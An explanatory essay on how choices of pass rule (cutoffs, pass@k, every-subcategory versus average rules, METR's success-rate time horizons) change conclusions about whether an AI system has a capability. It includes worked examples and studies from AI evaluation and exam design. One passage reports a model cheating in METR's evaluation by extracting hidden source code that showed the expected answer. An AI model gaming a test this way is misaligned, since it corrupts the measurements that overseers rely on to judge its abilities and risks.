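# How the choice of pass thresholds shapes conclusions about whether an AI has a capability

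## From test scores to the claim that an AI has a capability

A capability claim states that an AI system can or cannot do a certain kind of thing, such as translate a contract or find security flaws in software. Companies make such claims when they launch products, and scientists make them in papers. Some safety policies and laws attach duties to them. The evidence is usually a test (also called a "benchmark" or "evaluation"), which is a set of questions or tasks plus a way of marking the answers. Tests produce numbers, but a capability claim is a yes or a no, so somebody has to pick a pass rule, which is the whole procedure for turning results into a verdict of yes, no or undecided.

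Two people can agree on every answer a model gave and still disagree about what it can do, because they have different pass rules in mind and often haven't stated them. NIST, the US standards agency, described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 call for comments on draft guidance.

### From one question to a verdict

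Take an invented test of some broad capability. Its designers have split the capability into five subcategories, A to E, and written 40 questions for each, every one with four possible answers. A model answers each question once:

| Subcategory | Right answers (of 40) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 90% |
| B | 34 | 85% |
| C | 30 | 75% |
| D | 25 | 62.5% |
| E | 14 | 35% |
| All five | 139 (of 200) | 69.5% |

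A test score is built from single questions, each marked right or wrong. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Evaluators therefore often ask each question several times, and they need a rule for combining the results. They can count the question as solved if any attempt succeeds, or only if most do, or they can record the fraction that succeed. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, points out that this choice affects what the test measures.

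Results on single questions are then combined into a score for each subcategory, and the subcategory scores into an overall score. The Network recommends using the mean to measure typical performance and worst-case figures to assess risk. The invented model's mean is 69.5 percent. If "worst case" means the weakest subcategory, its worst-case score is 35 percent.

To reach a verdict, someone must then choose a cutoff, the score at or above which the result counts as a pass, and decide whether the model has to reach it in every subcategory, in most of them, or just on average. The guide doesn't cover these last steps because the Network left the interpretation of results out of its scope.

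A and B suggest that the model has the capability, and E suggests that it doesn't. More arithmetic won't resolve this disagreement until someone has specified what the 200 questions represent and what counts as having a capability.

Construct validity, a problem psychologists know well from intelligence and personality tests, is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) notes that it matters most for abstract abilities such as "reasoning", because nobody can check those directly. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) break the problem into separate inferences. A score by itself supports a conclusion about fresh questions from the same source, provided that the model has not seen the test questions and that they are a fair and large enough sample. Each further inference takes more evidence: that the model would do equally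 well on other tests of the same ability, that results on several tests show the ability itself, and that the ability justifies a decision. The two philosophers compare these inferences to the spans of a bridge, an image from the testing theorist Michael Kane, because the conclusion fails if any one of them does.

One of their cases shows a problem with relying on cutoffs. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers long used to measure progress in image recognition. When another team rebuilt the collection using the original method, existing models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on the copy, but their ranking stayed the same. Comparisons between models therefore still held, but a drop of that size would take a model from 85 percent to below a cutoff of 80, so it would fail on the copy even though the model itself hadn't changed.

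### What "has a capability" could mean

Philosophers have argued for a century about what it means to be able to do something, mostly with people in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes abilities only to agents, so a glass has a disposition to break but not an ability to break. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin apply this philosophical work to AI models without taking a position on whether the models are agents. They hold, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried".

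A model has to succeed reliably to be credited with an ability, so asking it one question and checking the answer is too crude a test. Their running example is a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If Kevin gets one vase right, he may have been lucky. They also imagine a program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and prints random fragments of text. It has a tiny chance of printing the correct answer to any question, but nobody would conclude that it can do everything.

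Failure can also mislead. Kevin may fail because he is distracted or the room is dark, without having lost his ability to judge porcelain. His ability depends on whether he would succeed reliably under some conditions. But even reliable success can have the wrong cause. Kevin might have memorised these particular vases, or he might be sorting them by how worn they look, which happens to give the right result for this batch. Harding and Sharadin cite a real case in which the language model BERT scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely through shortcuts such as answering yes when the two shared enough words. Its performance fell when researchers wrote sentences for which the shortcuts give wrong answers.

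This is why the clause about trying is needed. The two philosophers define trying without referring to a mind. On their definition, a model is trying to do X when aiming at X is the best explanation of its output. They propose checking whether the output changes when the question changes in a way that matters for X, and stays the same when the question is reworded in a way that doesn't. Suppose a user instructs a model to print 57 whatever happens and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model prints 57, which is correct. If the user replaces 23 with 24, the model still prints 57, so it was not trying to add.

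Under Harding and Sharadin's procedure, evaluators throw out the answers on which the model was not trying and judge it on the rest. Suppose the invented model refused 12 of the 40 questions in subcategory E because its safety training makes it avoid the subject. Its score is 14 of 40, or 35 percent, if the refusals count as errors, and 14 of 28, or 50 percent, if they are left out. Harding and Sharadin caution that the evidence gets weaker as the model tries fewer questions.

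The definition relies on the word "reliably" but attaches no number to it. Harding and Sharadin write at one point of "some sufficient number" of successes, and in a footnote they accept that the threshold depends on the capability. With something like hate speech, a single situation in which the model produces it may be cause for concern. That seems right. A program that succeeds 35 percent of the time is useless as a translator but alarming as a writer of working malware. So even someone who accepts the whole account has to choose a threshold before using it to decide whether a model has a capability. This fits the view of philosophers who treat abilities as matters of degree, such as Jaster, who holds in *Agents' Abilities* that statements about abilities also depend on context. A yes-or-no answer requires a cutoff on a scale, and where the cutoff belongs depends on the purpose of the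 person asking.

The same test answers can be interpreted under competing theories of capability. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) argues that every benchmark score presupposes such a theory, usually an unstated one. Most AI tests rely on the simplest, classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error and capability is the average over all questions. In item response theory, the chance of a right answer rises with the AI's ability and falls with the question's difficulty. Cognitive diagnostic models replace the single number with a list of skills. In the usual version, an AI that has every skill a question needs answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip. An AI that lacks at least one of those skills answers correctly with probability g, the chance of a lucky guess or a shortcut.

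Jo and Wilson applied these theories to seven openly available models on eight kinds of task. Averages and item response theory mostly ranked the models alike, but one model had the same accuracy on two of the tasks and a higher estimated ability on the one with harder questions. Under one list of skills, poor scores on film recommendations could only mean poor social reasoning. When Jo and Wilson used a theory that added world knowledge, which could explain some of the poor scores, the estimates of social reasoning rose markedly, even though the models' answers were the same.

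### Two ways to be wrong

A verdict can be a false positive, which credits a model with a capability it lacks, or a false negative, which denies it one it has. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, illustrate these errors with a student who passes an exam by cheating, without knowing the subject, and another who knows it but fails out of nerves. They argue that researchers who study language models guard against false positives but tend to overlook false negatives. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly cautions that neither one success nor one failure is enough to show whether a model has a capacity.

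Like a nervous student, a language model can fail a test of something it is able to do. In one study that Millière and Rathkopf describe, people beat language models at grammatical agreement in sentences with clauses nested inside clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he put a few worked examples in the models' prompts, they did as well as the people or better. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the same model can fail a problem when that reasoning must be short and solve it when the limit is longer.

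Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance in a test, through better prompts, tools, retries or further training. Weak elicitation produces false negatives. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of conditions, so failing a test doesn't rule the capability out when the model might succeed under conditions nobody tried. They also count success after a little extra training as indirect evidence of a capability, since a model that needs so little training to learn a task probably had the ability already.

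Elicitation can also make a score too high if evaluators refine their prompts on the same questions that decide the score. To prevent this, the International Network advises them, as a rule of thumb, to explore on a handful of questions, tune on 70 to 80 percent, and keep the remaining 20 to 30 percent untouched for the final result. That would leave only 40 to 60 of the invented test's 200 questions to count toward the score.

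Which error is worse depends on who acts on the verdict. For a company choosing software, a false positive is worse, because the company pays for the tool and then has to redo the work. A false negative makes it miss a good product, but there are usually others on the market. Buyers' priorities also differ, however. The Network gives the example of an AI system that screens job applicants. One firm may mainly want to avoid missing strong candidates and another to keep unqualified ones out, so each would test the system differently.

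For a scientist, wrongly crediting an AI with a capability and wrongly denying it one both put a falsehood into the literature, so there is less reason to prefer one error to the other, though there is still some. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a contest to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out, in which all 160 submitted models did poorly. Wrongly concluding that such outcomes are unpredictable could deprive people of useful policies, while the opposite mistake could inflate trust in algorithms that then harm the people they are supposed to help. Philosophers call this inductive risk, and it means that how much evidence a claim needs depends partly on what happens if it is false.

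Safety teams that test whether a model could help someone do serious harm have the strongest reason to fear false negatives. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), who are practitioners in cybersecurity testing, warn that an evaluation that misses a dangerous capability can lead to decisions with grave consequences. They also warn that too strict a test restricts useful models unnecessarily, and that people may no longer trust it when a real danger appears. They recommend starting with the decision at stake, then identifying the threats, the capabilities an attacker would need, and finally a threshold, which everyone should agree on before the test is run. Companies and legislators also have to weigh missed dangers against false alarms when they write trigger thresholds, the levels of capability at which further safeguards or duties apply.

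The invented table shows why it helps to agree on a rule beforehand, since anyone who has seen the scores can find a rule that gives the verdict they wanted. The table leaves open whether the model has the capability, and a reasonable response to it depends on the reader's purpose. A buyer whose staff would use the model mainly for the work in subcategory E has good reason to read the table as a no. A scientist would probably want to know whether clearer wording or more thinking time raises the score in E before publishing anything. If the capability were breaking into computer networks, a safety team might worry about the 90 percent in A despite the low score in E, because a human accomplice could supply the missing part.

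## How many attempts at a task must succeed

The invented model answered each of its 200 questions once. If it had attempted each question several times, its score would have depended on how many attempts had to succeed for the question to count as passed.

The most lenient common rule counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. Researchers call the resulting score pass@k, so pass@3 allows three attempts. The average success rate, or pass@1, is the share of all attempts that succeed, which is also the chance that a single attempt will succeed. The strictest rule counts a task as solved only if all k attempts succeed.

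Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which leaves 1 − (1 − p)^k as the chance of at least one success. The chance that all k succeed is p^k. With p = 0.7 and three attempts, the scores are:

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success | 1 − 0.3³ | 97.3% |
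| Average success rate | 0.7 | 70% |
| Success every time | 0.7³ | 34.3% |

Suppose a model has a 70 percent chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. With ten attempts, its score rises above 99.99 percent if one success is enough, but falls to 2.8 percent if all ten must succeed. A pass@k score therefore means little to a reader who doesn't know k.

Evaluators often run more than k attempts and calculate the score as the share of all possible sets of k attempts that include at least one success. Chen and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI used this method in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. If a model succeeds in two of ten attempts, 64 of the 120 possible sets of three include a success, so its pass@3 on that task is 53.3 percent. Using the observed success rate directly, as 1 − (1 − 0.2)³, gives 48.8 percent, and this shortcut gives scores that are too low on average.

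### Why repeated attempts are rarely independent

The formulas work for a single task that a model starts afresh each time. They usually give wrong results for a whole test, because p differs from task to task. If a test has two tasks, one that a model always solves and one that it never solves, the model's average is 50 percent. Its scores for succeeding at least once and for succeeding every time are also 50 percent, however many attempts it gets. With p set to the average, the formulas would predict 87.5 percent for at least one success in three attempts and 12.5 percent for three out of three.

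Real results lie between these extremes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements by a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*, published all three scores for seven AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The agents worked in a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar, and each had three attempts at 160 tasks per capability. The table gives the English results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, next to what the formulas would predict from its average:

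| Capability | Average | At least 1 of 3 | Formula | All 3 | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 84.0% | 95.6% | 99.6% | 67.7% | 59.3% |
| Execution | 79.4% | 88.1% | 99.1% | 69.4% | 50.1% |
| Adaptability | 63.9% | 75.6% | 95.3% | 49.4% | 26.1% |
| Ambiguity | 58.0% | 71.6% | 92.6% | 43.2% | 19.5% |

In every row, retries help less than independence would predict, and the model succeeds on all of its attempts more often than independence would predict. Both results follow mathematically whenever tasks differ in difficulty, because extra attempts don't help on tasks the model can't do and don't produce failures on tasks it always does.

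The spread is still wide enough to change the conclusion. With a cutoff of 70 percent, Opus 4.7 has all four capabilities if one success in three attempts is enough, two if its average success rate is used, and none if all three attempts must succeed (although execution misses by less than a point). The ranking changes too. Search scores higher than execution under the first two rules and 1.7 points lower under the strictest, but that last gap is too small to support much of a conclusion with only 160 tasks.

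The number of attempts that must succeed also affects conclusions about how well an AI works in different languages. Opus 4.7 did worse in the ten other languages than in English. The gap was 14.0 points in average success, 9.1 points when one success in three attempts was enough, and 17.5 points when all three had to succeed. It could often still find the solution in Turkish or Hindi, but less reliably. For most of the other agents, Caciolai and colleagues found that extra attempts didn't recover the loss, because the same tasks failed each time.

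Errors in the test caused some of those repeated failures. Caciolai and colleagues examined tasks on which Opus 4.7 did worse in another language than in English. On tasks it never completed in the other language, they attributed 59 percent of the failures to translation errors and 33 percent to the agent. On tasks it completed in some attempts, they attributed 12 percent to translation errors and 75 percent to the agent. A mistranslated task can make every attempt fail, so repeated failure is a reason to check the task before concluding that the model lacks the capability.

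### The length of task a model can do half the time

METR's best-known measure, the 50 percent time horizon, has a success rate built into its definition. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model should succeed half the time. The time horizon describes how hard the task is rather than how long the model works, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

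To find a horizon, METR first times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The model then attempts each task several times. Its success rate generally falls as tasks get longer, and METR fits a smooth curve to this decline. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives the formula, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the predicted chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. For 80 percent, it gives a length of h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than h and is much shorter when the curve is shallow.

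METR put the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model on this measure in March 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes, but its 80 percent horizon was only about 1 hour 10 minutes. METR also has figures for earlier models, based on an older set of tasks. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, relays both figures for GPT-5, and METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives the 50 percent figure for that model.

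| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 32 min | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | about 10 |

"Opus 4.6 can do tasks that take an expert a day" and "Opus 4.6 can do tasks that take an expert an hour" are both fair summaries of the same curve at different success rates. The choice of success rate also affects which model ranks higher. Opus 4.5 has a far longer 50 percent horizon than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but a slightly shorter 80 percent horizon.

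The same thing happened in July 2025 with xAI's Grok 4. METR (2026), comparing its old and new task sets, lists the original 50 percent horizons as 109 minutes for Grok 4 and 94 for OpenAI's o3. But when GPT-5 came out that August, tdo gave the previous best at 80 percent as 20 minutes, shared by o3 and Claude Opus 4, so Grok 4 was behind both. A model with a shallow curve can be ahead on long tasks and behind on short ones, so which model is best depends on where you compare the curves. Grok 4's lead at 50 percent was also uncertain, since METR's intervals were 48 to 235 minutes for Grok 4 and 48 to 165 for o3.

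Part of the gap between the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons comes from the shape of the fitted curve. The formula predicts that a model will almost never fail very short tasks, so a few such failures make the whole curve shallower. METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved, and its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent and raises their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. The 80 percent horizon still seems clearly shorter, but a ratio of ten may overstate the difference.

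Stricter success rates are even harder to measure. Extending the formula to 99 percent would give Opus 4.6 a horizon of roughly 20 seconds, which reflects the shape of the curve more than the model's ability. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons because they would require many more very short tasks and would be very sensitive to any broken ones. Even the 50 percent figures can rest on few tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay, only 14 tasks were in the range of one to four hours, where the horizons of the leading models of 2025 fell.

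Evaluators must also decide what counts as a success. When OpenAI gave METR early access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts.

The tasks are also now too easy for the strongest models. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the task set it used for Opus 4.6. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since published new measurements for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they added tasks that would take people far longer and others that are more open-ended.

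### When every part of an answer must be right

The formula for success every time also applies inside a single answer. A long multiplication is right only if every digit is right, and a program may fail because of one bad line. If an answer has ten parts and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^10:

| Each part right | Whole answer right |
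|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Raising accuracy on the parts from 50 to 70 percent barely changes the right-hand column, but the smaller increase from 80 to 95 percent takes a fully correct answer from rare to likely. Someone who sees only whether whole answers are correct would think the capability had appeared suddenly.

This calculation was central to a dispute over "emergent" abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) used the word for abilities that larger models have but smaller ones lack, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Its examples included arithmetic tasks on which models scored near zero until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply. This was disturbing for safety because it suggested that a dangerous ability could appear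 without warning.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often came from the scoring. When they measured how far arithmetic answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 family of models were from the correct string of digits, instead of marking each answer right or wrong, the jump turned into steady improvement. They also found that over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two ways of scoring. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model rated the correct option above all the others.

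One reply came from Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper. He pointed out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has little use for partial credit for 37. This seems right. If only a complete answer is useful, the jump is real for the user, even when the underlying skill has grown smoothly. But that doesn't show the jump was unpredictable, because a researcher who had tracked the individual digits might have seen it coming.

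Du and colleagues made a stronger objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They compared models by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size. On some tests, performance rose above guessing only once the loss fell below a certain point. This happened even with smooth scores, so scoring can't explain those cases.

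Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, let small models try a task until they succeeded. This can take a great many attempts, but it reveals success rates so low that an ordinary test would record them as zero. Much of the progress that had seemed sudden had begun earlier. But they also found a case in which performance grew faster than the usual scaling formulas allow.

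The 2023 critique therefore explains many but not all of the jumps. A low score on an all-or-nothing test doesn't show that a model is far from passing. In the table above, a model that gets 80 percent of the parts right looks far from passing at a 50 percent cutoff, but one that gets 95 percent right passes. Giving credit for partly correct answers reveals progress earlier, although evaluators must then decide how much partial success counts as a pass.

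If a long task were a chain of equal steps, each with the same chance of failure, METR's 80 percent horizon would be about a third of its 50 percent horizon. In METR's estimates, it is between a tenth and a fifth of the 50 percent horizon. Tasks that take people the same time evidently vary considerably in how hard they are for a model, and models sometimes fail trivial ones.

### Matching the rule to the question

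One success is enough for someone who can easily retry and can recognise success. A person trying to break into a computer system is often in this position, because they can tell whether they got in. Pass@k with a large k suits this case, but the evaluator still has to decide how large. The security company Irregular proposes estimating the monetary cost of the attempts instead.

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* defines expected cost per success as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On one of the company's hacking challenges, which involved a misused encryption method, a leading model succeeded in 1.7 percent of attempts at an average cost of $3.81 each, or $224 per success. On another, which involved moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, the model succeeded more often, in 4.16 percent of attempts, but each attempt cost $40.18, or $965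 per success. The second challenge therefore looks easier for the model when ranked by success rate but harder when ranked by cost per success, which is more than four times as high.

Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved even if the success rate is low, as long as the cost is manageable. A success rate of 1.7 percent would fail almost any cutoff, yet many criminals could afford the average cost of $224 per success, though some would have to pay more. If attempts are independent, one success takes about 59 attempts on average, but an attacker who stops there has only a 64 percent chance of having succeeded. A 95 percent chance takes about 175 attempts and costs some $670, which is still a small obstacle.

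Failure to solve a task after $10,000 of attempts is much stronger evidence that a model can't do it than failure after $2, so Irregular wants reports of unsolved tasks to include the amount spent. The measure is imperfect because prices fall over time, a skilled attacker may get more out of each dollar than the evaluators did, and test systems often lack the active defences of real ones.

When a failed attempt can hurt the chances of later ones, the chance of success within the first few attempts matters more than the cost of making a hundred. For example, an intruder who targets one well-guarded network may alert its defenders on the first try and lose the way in.

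A reader's comment under *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the speed of AI progress, suggests that users need a higher success rate from a model when they can't easily check the result or when failure has serious consequences. A programmer with good automatic tests can throw away bad attempts, so their effective success rate is close to pass@k, while someone who asks once and has to trust the answer gets the average success rate. Unattended work usually needs success every time. If an agent handles a daily job correctly 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 36 percent chance of getting through 20 working days without a mistake.

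How failures are spread across tasks can matter as much as how many there are. Suppose two agents both average 70 percent on 100 tasks. The first always solves the same 70 and never solves the remaining 30, while the second has a 70 percent chance of solving any task on each attempt. An employer who knows which 70 tasks the first agent solves can let it do them unsupervised, but would have to supervise the second on every task. An attacker who can retry would prefer the second agent, because with enough attempts it will solve all 100.

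## Passing every subcategory, most of them, or on average

After scoring each subcategory, evaluators need a rule for combining the scores into a verdict. Under an all-subcategory rule, the model must reach the cutoff in every subcategory. Under a majority rule, it must reach the cutoff in more than half of them. Under an average rule, only the mean over all subcategories has to reach it.

The invented model scored 90, 85, 75, 62.5 and 35 percent in its five subcategories. With a cutoff of 60 percent, it passes under the average rule because its mean is 69.5 percent. It also passes under the majority rule because it clears the cutoff in four of the five subcategories. It fails under the all-subcategory rule because it scored only 35 percent in E.

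With an odd number of subcategories, each rule compares a single number with the cutoff: the lowest score for the all-subcategory rule, the middle score for the majority rule and the mean for the average rule. For the invented model these are 35, 75 and 69.5 percent, so the verdicts depend on the cutoff as follows:

| Cutoff | All subcategories | Majority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | pass | pass | pass |
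| 60% | fail | pass | pass |
| 70% | fail | pass | fail |
| 80% | fail | fail | fail |

A model that reaches the cutoff in every subcategory also passes under the majority and average rules, but those two rules can disagree in either direction. With a cutoff of 60, a model with two scores of 100 and three of 50 passes on average, at 70, but fails the majority rule because only two of its five scores reach the cutoff. A model with three scores of 65 and two of 10 passes by majority but fails on average, at 43.

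### What examiners know about these rules

Exam designers have long argued about this choice under other names. Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, call a rule compensatory if good results in one part can make up for bad results in another, and conjunctive if students must pass every part. The average rule is compensatory and the all-subcategory rule is conjunctive. They also describe disjunctive rules, under which one pass is enough (as when a student may retake an exam), and mixed rules, such as passing three courses out of five, which is a majority rule.

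The number of people who pass can differ greatly depending on the rule. *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* (Toale, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in Ireland that tested 13 surgical trainees at eight stations, each with a simulated procedure and its own pass mark. Nine trainees reached the overall mark, and all nine also passed at least half of the stations, but only one passed all eight.

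All seven senior trainees, who were in their last four years of training, were among the nine. A rule requiring a pass at every station would have failed at least six of them. That could mean the rule is too strict, or that surgeons close to finishing their training still have gaps. Two stations, one of them an emergency operation on an injured liver, had pass rates of 31 percent, so the results under the strict rule depended heavily on where the examiners had set the pass marks for those two stations.

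Teachers in the health professions often insist that students pass every paper, whatever their total score, according to *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals*. The usual objection is that luck affects the total less than the score on any one part, because the total draws on more questions. Möltner and colleagues quote Zieky and Perie's warning in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* that when students must pass every part, "the least reliable score controls whether a student will pass."

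Requiring a pass on every exam doesn't always make the overall verdict less consistent than the verdict from the least consistent exam. Möltner and colleagues studied 147 medical students in Heidelberg who had to pass three exams. They estimated how well the verdicts would agree with those from an equivalent set of exams, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The combined verdict scored 0.47, and the single exams scored between 0.33 and 0.41. All of these scores are low, mainly because so few students failed and most of those who did were close to the pass mark.

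Retakes had a larger effect. If students had one try at each exam, about 17 percent of those who lacked the required knowledge would pass all three. With the two retakes per exam that Heidelberg allowed, more than half would pass all three, assuming they learned nothing between attempts. An AI test that requires success in every subcategory but allows several attempts at each has the same weakness.

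### Dividing a test more finely

The all-subcategory rule becomes harder to pass as the number of subcategories grows. If a model has a 70 percent chance of clearing the cutoff in each of n subcategories, and the results are independent, its chance of clearing all of them is 0.7^n. Its chance of passing the majority rule is the probability that it clears more than half.

| Number of subcategories | Clears all | Clears more than half |
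|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 34% | 78% |
| 5 | 17% | 84% |
| 10 | 3% | 85% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 95% |

Splitting five subcategories into ten cuts the chance of passing every one from 17 to 3 percent, even if the model is as likely to pass each new subcategory as it was to pass each old one. To have a 70 percent chance of passing all ten, the model would need a 96.5 percent chance in each. The same split raises the chance of passing a majority, because the model is more likely than not to pass each subcategory. If its chance in each were 40 percent, adding subcategories would make passing a majority less likely.

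The result depends on how questions are grouped into subcategories as well as on how many subcategories there are. If the designers of the invented test had put A and E in one subcategory, the model would have got 50 of the 80 questions in it right, or 62.5 percent. Its four subcategory scores would then be 62.5, 85, 75 and 62.5 percent, and it would pass under the all-subcategory rule at a cutoff of 60 with the same 200 answers.

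The results under the other two rules also depend on how the designers divide the subcategories. Suppose they split E into three, the model scores about 35 percent in each, and all seven subcategories count equally. The mean drops from 69.5 to 59.6 percent, so the model now fails on average. It still passes a majority, four out of seven, but it would not if E were split into four.

Taking the subcategories from a theory that existed before anyone tested the model prevents designers from choosing them to get a particular verdict. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), argues that when a definition borrows its list of abilities from psychology, nobody can narrow the list after seeing a system's results without openly declaring a revision. However, the borrowed list may not divide an AI's abilities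 in the right places.

### When strengths and weaknesses go together

Subcategory results are rarely independent. People and models that fail one exam are more likely to fail another. In Heidelberg, four students failed the first written exam, five failed the second and one failed the practical exam. If the failures had been independent, about ten students would have failed at least one exam. Only seven did, because some failed more than one.

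Correlation between subcategory scores makes the all-subcategory rule easier to pass. If a model always clears either every subcategory or none, all three rules give the same verdict and the number of subcategories makes no difference. The middle column below assumes the underlying scores follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. The 70 percent chance is best read here as the share of comparable models that clear a given subcategory.

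| Result | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clears all of five | 17% | 37% | 70% |
| Clears at least three of five | 84% | 74% | 70% |
| Clears all of ten | 3% | 25% | 70% |

For language models, a correlation of about 0.5 may be realistic. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 15 cognitive functions, such as judging one's own confidence or inferring what other people believe, and grouped the functions into four dimensions. The standard deviation of the models' scores was between 6.8 and 9.6 points within the dimensions and 6.5 points for the overall average. The overall figure would have been about 4 points if the dimensions were uncorrelated and about 8 if they were perfectly correlated. The observed 6.5 implies a typical correlation of about 0.5, though this is a rough estimate from published ranges.

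Mental abilities are correlated in people. This is one of the best-established findings of intelligence research, and it is part of the reason a single IQ score is informative. It is rare, and a sign of a neurological condition, for a person to be excellent at mathematics but unable to form new memories, yet until recently this profile was normal for AI systems. An average score can therefore be a fair summary of most people's abilities but a misleading summary of an AI system's, even if both take the same test.

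### Between the average and the minimum

The all-subcategory and average rules are the ends of a continuous range. The generalized mean of scores s₁ to sₙ, each on a scale from 0 to 1, is

M = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

where the exponent p determines how far a high score can make up for a low one. With p = 1, M is the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the nth root of all the scores multiplied together. With p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of 1/s. As p falls without limit, M approaches the lowest score, and as p rises without limit, it approaches the highest.

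Scores of 90 and 10 percent have an arithmetic mean of 50 percent, a geometric mean of 30 percent and a harmonic mean of 18 percent. Two scores of 50 percent have a mean of 50 percent by all three methods. The lower the exponent p in the generalized mean, the more an uneven profile lowers the overall score.

For the invented model, the results are:

| p | Name | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary mean | 69.5% |
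| 0 | geometric mean | 66.0% |
| −1 | harmonic mean | 61.9% |
| −2 | | 57.5% |
| no lower limit | minimum | 35% |

It passes a 60 percent cutoff on the first three subcategories and fails on the other two. A score of 35 percent isn't low enough to reverse the result under the geometric or harmonic mean.

### A dispute over how general GPT-5 was

These formulas became part of a public argument in late 2025. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defined AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper weights ten broad abilities at 10 percent each, taking them from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent in total, and its successor GPT-5 scored 58 percent.

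| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 50% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| Mean | 27% | 58% |

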